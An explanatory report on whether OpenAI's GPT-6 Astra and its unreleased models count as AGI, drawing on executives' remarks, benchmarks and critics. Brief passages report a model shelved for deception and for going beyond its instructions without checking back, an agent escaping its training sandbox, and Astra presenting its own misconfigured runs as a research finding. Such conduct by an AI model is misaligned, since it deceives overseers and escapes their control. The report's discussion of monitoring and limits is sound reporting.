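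Someone who agrees with Brockman that Astra is AGI could argue that OpenAI had an internal AGI in early August, since it had Astra in-house for at least a month before releasing it. Any stronger system it has built since would also qualify. The argument is valid, but it applies to Altman's prediction only if Altman also thinks Astra is AGI. The statement is some evidence that he might soon. Brockman and Altman run the company together and see the same models, so if Brockman thinks those models have reached AGI, a moderately better system might be enough to convince Altman.

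On either reading, the statement did not announce an *internal* AGI. Brockman was launching a product. Some organizations got access to it that day, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. He told reporters nothing about a more capable system behind it. People can infer from his remarks that OpenAI has an internal AGI, but that would not be an announcement by the company. This matters to anyone who has to resolve a question with a written deadline, such as the people who run prediction markets, because a rule that requires OpenAI to announce AGI would give a different answer from one that accepts an executive's belief.

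Brockman's statement does not help establish whether Astra meets a standard that outsiders can check, because he named no definition or threshold. He left the judgement to each reader, so Astra could be AGI for one person and not for another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that the launch omitted one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work, which would have been more relevant to the Charter definition than most of the scores OpenAI published.

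### How observers responded

Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, was more annoyed by the manner of the claim than by its content. He was disappointed that OpenAI was so "flippant" about a term it had helped make loaded. He argued that telling the press about AGI alongside a new model, however carefully, makes it sound as if the world will change overnight, when nothing will. His computer still could not automatically arrange his mother's trip home from the airport. He also doubted that everything would change in a single moment.

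Brockman had already agreed with him on that last point when he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces. But this makes the closing line harder to defend, because it welcomes people as though AGI had arrived at a single moment.

Siegler thought another detail from the briefing might matter more. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for an OpenAI release. Siegler connected this with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. If that work accelerates, he wrote, it would arguably be far more important than a declaration of AGI. This is a good point, because faster progress would have effects whatever anyone called the result. But Clark's remark alone does not show how much the earlier models contributed.

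Thompson raised a more technical doubt with Brockman before the launch. He associates AGI with learning, and language models mostly stop learning after training. He thought AI agents had recently progressed because they were now able to write notes and read them later. He asked whether that was the end state, or whether AGI required a model that learns continuously. Altman had pointed out the same gap in July.

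Brockman replied that it doesn't matter whether the system learns by changing the model itself or by keeping a notepad, as long as it behaves as one would expect of a real AI, one that "can learn from you" and adapt to what you need. He thought notepads had worked "unreasonably far". With Astra, OpenAI released a feature that lets the model keep searchable notes across long programming sessions. The reply is partly fair, since an accountant who relies on a notebook still knows the client's affairs, but it leaves open whether note-taking produces the behaviour Brockman described. He admitted that he did not know what would come next, saying "we'll see what the future holds".

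Academic critics were blunter. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be "amazed" if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is very likely right that such things exist. But his standard is much stricter than the Charter's, because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still fail at some task that any child finds easy. His objection is therefore a good argument against the claim that Astra equals the human mind, but a weak one against the claim that it meets OpenAI's definition.

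Walsh, also commenting on Altman, agreed that AGI was an irrelevant marketing term, but thought it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which in his view needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. This fits the company's plans for a stock-market listing, but Walsh and others who have suggested such a motive were inferring it.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, criticised the definitions. She argued that the Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and that it leaves out things such as care and ethical judgement. She also objected that "generally smarter than humans" does not specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She concluded that AGI has "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a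 benchmark problem", and that high scores on particular tests cannot show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence.

Johnson's objection is the most thorough, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one she drew. Her reason for not believing that Astra has achieved AGI is that there is no stable definition to judge it by. If so, nobody can establish that Astra *isn't* AGI either. Her argument shows that Brockman's claim is too vague to assess, not that it is false. Brockman more or less conceded this when he called AGI fuzzy, as did Altman when he called it poorly defined, but both still used the word.

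The ARC Prize Foundation had perhaps the best reason to welcome the claim, because its benchmark has "AGI" in its name and OpenAI highlighted Astra's near-perfect score on it. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of the foundation called Astra the best model it had ever tested. But Information Age quotes the foundation as saying after those tests, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh explained that the score would not be enough because the benchmark measures how efficiently a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, which is only one part of intelligence. The software around a model also affects its score. Forlini reported that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup and 66% with the benchmark's standard one.

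The plainest endorsement came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wrote on social media on Monday, 7 September, that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. He left out Brockman's "I think" and "might", and made the claim more flatly than anyone at OpenAI had. Huang's knowledge of the industry gives his opinion some weight, but Nvidia sells the processors that OpenAI depends on. Clark had told reporters that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the kind of chip Nvidia is known for, and Brockman told Thompson that "we need Nvidia, there's no question about it". Any company that believes AGI has arrived has a reason to buy more of Nvidia's chips. In the words Information Age quotes, Huang did not define AGI or offer a test by which anyone could check his claim.

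## What did OpenAI say and release from mid-September to early December?

In the three months after Brockman's briefing, OpenAI shelved one flagship model, released another and disclosed an unusual amount about unreleased systems. In remarks that OpenAI published or journalists quoted, nobody at the company called a particular system AGI, and Altman neither repeated nor withdrew his August prediction. He talked mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, and how people could stay in control of it.

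### Altman accepts a definition

Altman came closest to saying what he would count as AGI in his interview with Shontell on 11 September. According to the transcript, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), she asked whether he agreed with a working definition of AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically viable work", and he said yes. This is close to the Charter definition, but it uses "viable" instead of "valuable" and doesn't require the system to be highly autonomous.

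He immediately qualified this by saying that many people have very different definitions, and that anyone who gets "too hung up" on the exact one can lose sight of how much is happening. He thought people focused too much on "the pedantic: Are we there? Are we not there?"

In August, Altman had promised only a system that he would call AGI. Sixteen days after TIME published that promise, he agreed to a standard based on paid work. He was agreeing in passing to someone else's wording, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a binding test, but if he meant it, a system that proves great theorems but cannot do most jobs would not count. That is a stricter standard than he suggested when he told Heath that inventing new things is "very AGI-like".

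Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible argument that people can control and monitor it. Shontell reported that Altman would have no problem defying his investors if he needed to pause or stop development. OpenAI could therefore miss the December date for safety reasons, even if its researchers knew how to build the system.

### The flagship model OpenAI held back

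On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the decision later that day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

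OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Drawing on the Journal's report, Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that people had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help.

Under the Charter definition, AGI must be "highly autonomous", which includes being able to work without help. But a model that works alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions, with fewer people watching when it does. OpenAI may therefore find a system harder to release as it gets closer to the definition. If so, Altman was sensible to predict an internal system rather than a product.

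GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI can keep a model in-house when it is ready or nearly ready for launch. It is a weak candidate for AGI, though. The version number suggests an upgrade to GPT-6 Astra rather than a new generation, and neither Ray nor Gangwar quotes anyone at OpenAI describing it as AGI.

It is less clear what OpenAI did with the model afterwards. According to Ray, Jain told reporters that OpenAI wants its models to be safe during in-house development as well as after release. This suggests that a model can be too unsafe for OpenAI's own staff as well as for customers, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI stopped using this one. OpenAI did release cheaper models from the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and later GPT-6.1 Terra, so its objection was to one model, not the whole generation.

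On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risky system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it does not yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. If OpenAI follows its own guidelines, any training run that might produce AGI before the end of December will have to meet this extra requirement.

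Altman was more upbeat the next day at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, where he announced that the company had reached its goal of building "an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). The term suggests a junior worker who does only one kind of work.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the pair as "a new standard for professional work" and stressed better results for less money. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra beat its predecessor on a test of multi-step office work at less than a third of the cost. Astra costs developers $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

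This was a much plainer sales pitch than "Welcome to the AGI era", and the first reactions were mixed. Early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but conceded that it still had work to do. A few early complaints are weak evidence, but stopping too soon is a serious fault in anything meant to do a person's job unsupervised.

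GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale, so it is not the internal system in Altman's prediction. It is relevant to the prediction mainly because OpenAI presumably has something at least as capable in-house. Astra could be a repaired version of the shelved model or the product of separate work, and the name alone is not enough to tell which.

### What is known about the unreleased systems

OpenAI treats use by its own staff as a separate stage in a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. For internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behavior. An "internal system" is therefore a normal category at OpenAI, and models can do real work there before, or without, becoming products.

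The most impressive thing an unreleased OpenAI system has publicly done is solve the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations' solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth or can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems and offered $1 million for the answer. Altman told Fortune he had not expected AI to solve it so soon.

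This system is the strongest known candidate for AGI by the standard Altman used in August, because a solution to Navier–Stokes is plainly new and important. He knew about the result when he spoke to Shontell, days after the news came out, but he brushed aside the question "Are we there?" This is some evidence that he did not consider the system AGI, though he may have wanted to avoid a headline. The economic definition he accepted in the same answer would also give him a reason not to call it AGI, since very little paid work resembles proving theorems.

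Altman discussed the mathematics again on 29 October in *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, on Cheeky Pint (2026), the podcast of John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had once gone down inside the company. When Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code, Altman answered, "Not all the way," but he called it a crazy moment that made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't. Programmers at OpenAI evidently depend heavily on AI, but their experience is a poor guide to most jobs because they are among its keenest users and AI is strongest at programming.

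A second discovery became public in early December. Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found mathematical weaknesses in existing encryption, and the two companies told the US government, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). The National Security Agency urged organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist attack by quantum computers. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, brought their own deadlines forward to the first half of 2027. US agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat to the public.

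If unreleased models at two rival companies can find flaws in cryptography, that ability is weak evidence that OpenAI alone has something close to AGI. Either both companies have it, or finding such flaws does not require it.

### A number for an unreleased model

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published measurements of the company's internal models, which allow a rough comparison with its older ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that AI developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

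A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Researchers score the model by averaging, over a large body of text, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. This average is called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

The older figures are in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the figure for an unreleased OpenAI model is in 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). The right-hand column below converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms and are averaged per token, as is usual.

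| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.732 | 48% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 51–50% |

The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was only 0.08, and users noticed it at once. The unreleased model is a further 0.178 below GPT-4. It is 0.028 below the mathematics model, which is a little under half of the 0.060 between that model and the upper edge of Pachocki's range. So in November OpenAI had an internal model that predicted better than the one behind its first big mathematical results, but it had not reached the level where OpenAI's chief scientist expects the next major change.

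We can't tell from these scores whether the model is AGI. They measure pretraining, and a pretrained model still needs reinforcement learning before it can do long tasks on its own. They also miss what a model gains by reasoning step by step, which Pachocki notes does not lower its perplexity. Sixteen agents working together on a proof, as in the August demonstration, might be far more capable than we would expect from their score.

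In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the disclosure and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one of several measures. He also quoted a member of METR, which evaluates AI models, who praised OpenAI's openness but was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for deciding how fast developers should go.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI also temporarily stopped training and testing its most advanced models in September, when an agent broke out of its training sandbox. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It had already paused its largest reinforcement learning run in the summer, so the two interruptions came just before and just after Altman gave TIME his date.

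None of this is evidence that OpenAI regards any of its unreleased systems as AGI. Some are clearly stronger in some respects than anything it sells, and the proof and the cryptography make it more plausible that Altman could sincerely call one of them AGI, though that is a guess about his opinion.

### Limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. The byline is Altman, Brockman "and OpenAI", so this was a statement in the company's own name, unlike Brockman's remarks in September. They wrote about superintelligence as something to "look ahead" to, and asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far it may exceed human ability.

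Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. OpenAI backed perplexity as the shared measure and called it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin noted that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed, or what would happen to one that didn't.

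The authors also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future. This commitment does not rule out AGI by the end of the year, because a system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI by outperforming people at most paid work and still be well short of superintelligence.

Altman had argued for human control of AI all autumn. In September he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI. In November he told the New York Times that he and Brockman agreed it would be a "terrible idea" to hand control to AI, although they differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI development on the same day as OpenAI's post. Landymore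 (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and sarcastically suggested that Altman was in a position to act on his own worries.

### "The smartest thing humanity knows of"

The day after the post on limits, Altman appeared with Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, at Amazon's cloud computing conference in Las Vegas. He predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe and would help people discover new science, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026).

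Taken literally, this goes beyond AGI, because humans are the smartest things we know of and the model would have to be smarter than all of us. But Altman was speaking to cloud customers as OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon would offer GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's new cybersecurity model. "Smartest" is also even vaguer than "AGI", and could describe a machine that surpassed humans only in mathematics.

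Altman gave no release date for these models in his remarks in 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：下一代AI模型或将是人类接触过的“最聪明的事物* (2026). When Garman asked about 2027, Altman said that by the end of that year AI would be able to do completely different things from today. If OpenAI is already running an early version of the next class of models, that could be the system he had in mind in August, but if training finishes in the spring, the model will come too late for the end-of-2026 deadline.

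In an episode of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z* podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He thought even current models could clearly make new discoveries. He said the next generation, given enormous computing power and some way to learn from results, would invent things that people could not have invented before, from new computer chips to space elevators.

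In August, Altman had called invention AGI-like and expected Astra to do it first. By December he was treating new discoveries as something current models already make, and a harder kind of invention as the mark of the next generation. He could have concluded that his August criterion had been met, but in the reported remarks he did not, which fits his observation that people keep raising the standard for AGI.

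Altman was more cautious about recursive self-improvement. He said his confidence that a company could fully "push the button" on it without anything going wrong for people was "not super-high" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He therefore wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go, which he admitted was hard for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept.

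Altman considered such limits more important than a rule that everybody should get to use new models before their developers use them for automated research. This matters for internal AGI because that rule would prevent OpenAI from using a powerful system for its own research without the public knowing about it, while the limits Altman prefers would allow this as long as the system stayed below the agreed threshold.

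### Do the new words replace the prediction?

By December, Altman was talking about superintelligence and the singularity far more than about AGI, but he had used both terms before. *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026) reports that in July he had already placed humanity in the singularity, which he described on the *Relentless* podcast as a long exponential curve with no single tipping point. In December he placed humanity on the eve of the singularity, which is, if anything, a weaker claim. He had also brought up superintelligence with Heath before the Astra launch. So he was already using all three terms when he made the TIME prediction.

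The wording probably changed because Altman's subject did. He spent the autumn arguing about control, which is hardest with systems smarter than people, and "AGI" is the wrong word for those systems. The change could also be read as a quiet admission that AGI had arrived, since nobody needs to plan for superintelligence while human-level AI is still far off. But a company that believed it was 80% of the way to AGI would already have good reason to start arguing about control.

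In its new statements, OpenAI neither mentioned the prediction nor gave a new date or standard for it. The dates it did give were all later and concerned other things. Altman described what AI would do by the end of 2027. Pachocki warned that AI could greatly speed up AI development as soon as 2027. On the podcast, Altman could not make a confident prediction about 2029. These statements are equally compatible with OpenAI having or not having an internal AGI in December 2026.

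## Do OpenAI's systems meet any definition of AGI?

GPT-6 Astra probably does not meet the Charter definition of AGI, and it also seems to fall short of the most detailed academic definition. It does better by the standard Altman suggested in August, a model that invents things that matter. These assessments are as of 6 December 2026 and cover only Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, because outsiders can't test systems OpenAI hasn't released, which may be more advanced.

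### What would count as proof

The Charter definition is about paid work. To show that a system meets it, someone would have to compare the system, working without human help, with human workers on a fair sample of the work people do for pay, and find that it does better on more than half. Exceptional mathematical ability would count only to the extent that people are paid to do mathematics.

OpenAI's five levels range from chatbots to systems that can do the work of an entire organization. They are only short descriptions, so people have to decide for themselves what meets each one. The Decoder placed AGI at the top level. Good proof of reaching that level would be a real company that kept making money after an AI system took over all its work, from sales to bookkeeping.

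Altman's test is the easiest to pass, because a single discovery might be enough. Experts would have to agree that the result was new and important and that the model supplied the main ideas.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) gives the most precise standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and scores systems from 0% to 100%, where only 100% is AGI. Its many authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Gary Marcus, one of the best-known skeptics about language models.

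### The ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major intelligence tests for people now follow this theory. Each ability is worth 10 points.

| Ability | What a system has to do | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
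| General knowledge | Know common facts about the world, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand long documents, write well, find typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve unfamiliar problems, plan, infer what other people know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Hold text, sounds and images in mind and manipulate them | 2 | 4 |
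| Long-term memory storage | Learn new information and keep it | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpret and produce images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognize and produce speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Do simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Evaluators split each ability into narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points, with 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for working out what others believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 missed 2 of the induction points and the adaptation point, so it scored 7. The total score is the sum of all the points. There is no fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available, and two careful graders can disagree.

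The paper is from October 2025, long before Astra. Astra would surely score higher than GPT-5, but its most famous results, which are in mathematics, would not raise its score. GPT-5 already had the full 10 points for mathematics, and solving research problems earns no more points than doing calculus. Working memory is a likelier source of gains. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.3% on a test of picking out the right one of eight similar items in texts of up to a million tokens, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 73.8%.

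Long-term memory storage is the hardest part to judge. The sample tasks include recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Astra's searchable notes might let it pass some of these. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long inputs and external search as workarounds that hide the missing ability, and they suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model itself. This part counts for 10 points, so a grader who rejects Brockman's view that a notepad is good enough would give Astra at most 90%, even if it were perfect at everything else. The paper warns against relying on the total score, using the same example of a system that scores 90% but has a kind of amnesia.

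The overall score also depends on how the ten ability scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that give more weight to weak areas. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's score would drop from 57% to zero because its memory score is zero.

This definition has a weakness as a test of *human-level* AI, because a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten areas and many well-educated adults would miss points on mental rotation or musical judgment. It is also little help in judging whether a system could do a job, since it deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialized know-how and, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, does not settle whether a system may rely on someone prompting it. In its favor, the same paper notes that psychologists fixed the ten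 areas in advance, so a company can't pass by choosing the ones its model is good at.

### What Astra's headline scores measure

OpenAI put its scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at the top of its launch post. It listed its 59.3% score on Agents' Last Exam in a table further down.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a computer can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 83% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. This is a remarkable result, but the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so the score does not measure whether a model can choose a good question or solve one that nobody has solved.

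In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays small turn-based games without instructions. It has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it by trial and error. The organizers had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

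Astra did this with a setup that preserves its hidden reasoning between turns. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%, slightly below the 66% that Forlini reported at the launch. ARC Prize believes an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which Astra has not yet done. A high score would not be enough to show AGI, though, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life. The test also seems to have little room left to measure improvement, since OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol has 96.4% on ARC Prize's leaderboard.

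Agents' Last Exam is the closest of the three to the Charter definition because it tries to cover the economy broadly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's own GDPval as benchmarks that choose their fields by share of GDP or from O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. Astra's 59.3% was the best score in OpenAI's table, but only a few points above the 55.5% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra therefore looks less impressive on tests that are closer to ordinary work.

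Astra did not lead on every other measure either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index of overall capability, just ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164, but was three points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. In OpenAI's own table, Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1.

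### Discoveries that matter

Astra passes Altman's test if mathematics counts. With the launch, OpenAI published two results about the gaps between prime numbers. Mathematicians have long believed that infinitely many pairs of primes are only 2 apart, like 11 and 13, but nobody has proved it. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. In the second result, on unusually large gaps, Astra improved a term in the known bound that had not changed for more than 80 years.

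The word "helped" leaves some doubt about how much of the first result was Astra's own work. The importance of the results is less doubtful when the unreleased system's Navier–Stokes solution is included, because that problem is clearly hard.

It is less clear whether this extends to other fields. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents with $3,000 budgets did research on their own for six days. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and produced papers competently, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The papers were scored "reject" and "strong reject". Proofs suit AI because a machine can check each step, while in most sciences it takes much longer to find out that an idea is bad.

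If invention is the test for AGI, Anthropic's systems pass it as well as OpenAI's. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Altman's prediction might therefore be correct by his own test but lose most of its interest.

The same evidence puts OpenAI's systems at level four of five, innovators, at least in mathematics. But the scale implies that a system masters each level before the next, and Astra has not mastered level three, agents. It contributes to new theorems but still fails at many of the ordinary tasks one would give an agent. There is little public evidence that OpenAI's systems have reached level five.

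### Results on paid work

The best direct evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis, game development and video animation. The projects took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000 in total, or about 25 hours and nearly $600 each on average. An AI agent has to do the whole project, and judges decide whether the result is as good as a client would expect from a professional. The agent's score is the share of projects that pass.

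When the index came out, no system passed more than 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 15.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 (about 99 of the 240 projects) and 20.8% (about 50) for a model that Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, identifies as GPT-6 Astra.

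These figures come from a competitor, and OpenAI might get better results from its own model. But OpenAI has published few figures to replace them. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional work on a computer. On AutomationBench, another test of professional tasks, OpenAI reported 41.4% for Astra, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

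In a more realistic test, Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Astra and Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average, but a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

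In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for employees.

### Long software tasks

AI does best at programming, and METR measures the length of the programming tasks it can complete. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent try each task several times and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's "time horizon". A horizon of two hours means that the agent has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the agent itself needs.

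METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the best models had begun to exceed the test's range, and METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives several reasons why a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of anybody's job. Nearly all the test tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and a result that a program can grade, and agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. The human completion times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than somebody who has worked on it for years.

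GPT-5's results also varied widely around the averages. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. An employer would need to know in advance which group a new task belonged to.

### The Charter definition, worked through

Testing the Charter definition requires filling gaps that OpenAI left in it. One reasonable test measures the value of work by the wages paid for it, takes "most" to mean more than half of all wages, and compares the system with the people who now do each job.

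Astra has no body, so it can do only work that people do at a computer. It meets the definition if *d* × *a* is more than 0.5, where *d* is the share of all wages that goes to such work and *a* is the share of that work in which Astra outperforms people.

| Share of wages earned at a computer (*d*) | Share of that work the system must win (*a*) |
|---|---|
| 40% | Impossible, even at 100% |
| 60% | More than 83% |
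| 80% | More than 62.5% |
| 100% | More than 50% |

The last row also covers the view that physical work should not count at all. Even this least demanding version requires the system to beat people at more than half of all computer work.

The nearest available estimate of *a* is Astra's 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index, which fails in every row, as would Fable 5.2's 41.3%. A project passes the index if it is as good as a professional's, which is a more lenient standard than the Charter's requirement that the system *outperform* people.

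However, the true value of *a* could be far from 20.8%. The index contains a lot of design, animation and architecture, where a small visual flaw can make a project fail, and the economy has far more bookkeepers than animators. Astra may do better in jobs that consist mostly of text. It may also do worse, since each project in the index is self-contained and most jobs are not. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the index, GDPval and a third benchmark, and concluded that because their tasks are self-contained, even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions.

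Other tests don't show whether a system does most work better than people, either. Epoch's tasks come from one research organization, and METR's come mostly from software. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, their benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. But they picked the fields where they expect AI to matter most and intentionally left out government and real estate. That choice is sensible for tracking the best models, but it means GDPx can't show how a system performs across most work. None of these tests covers nursing, teaching a class, managing a team or holding the same job for six months.

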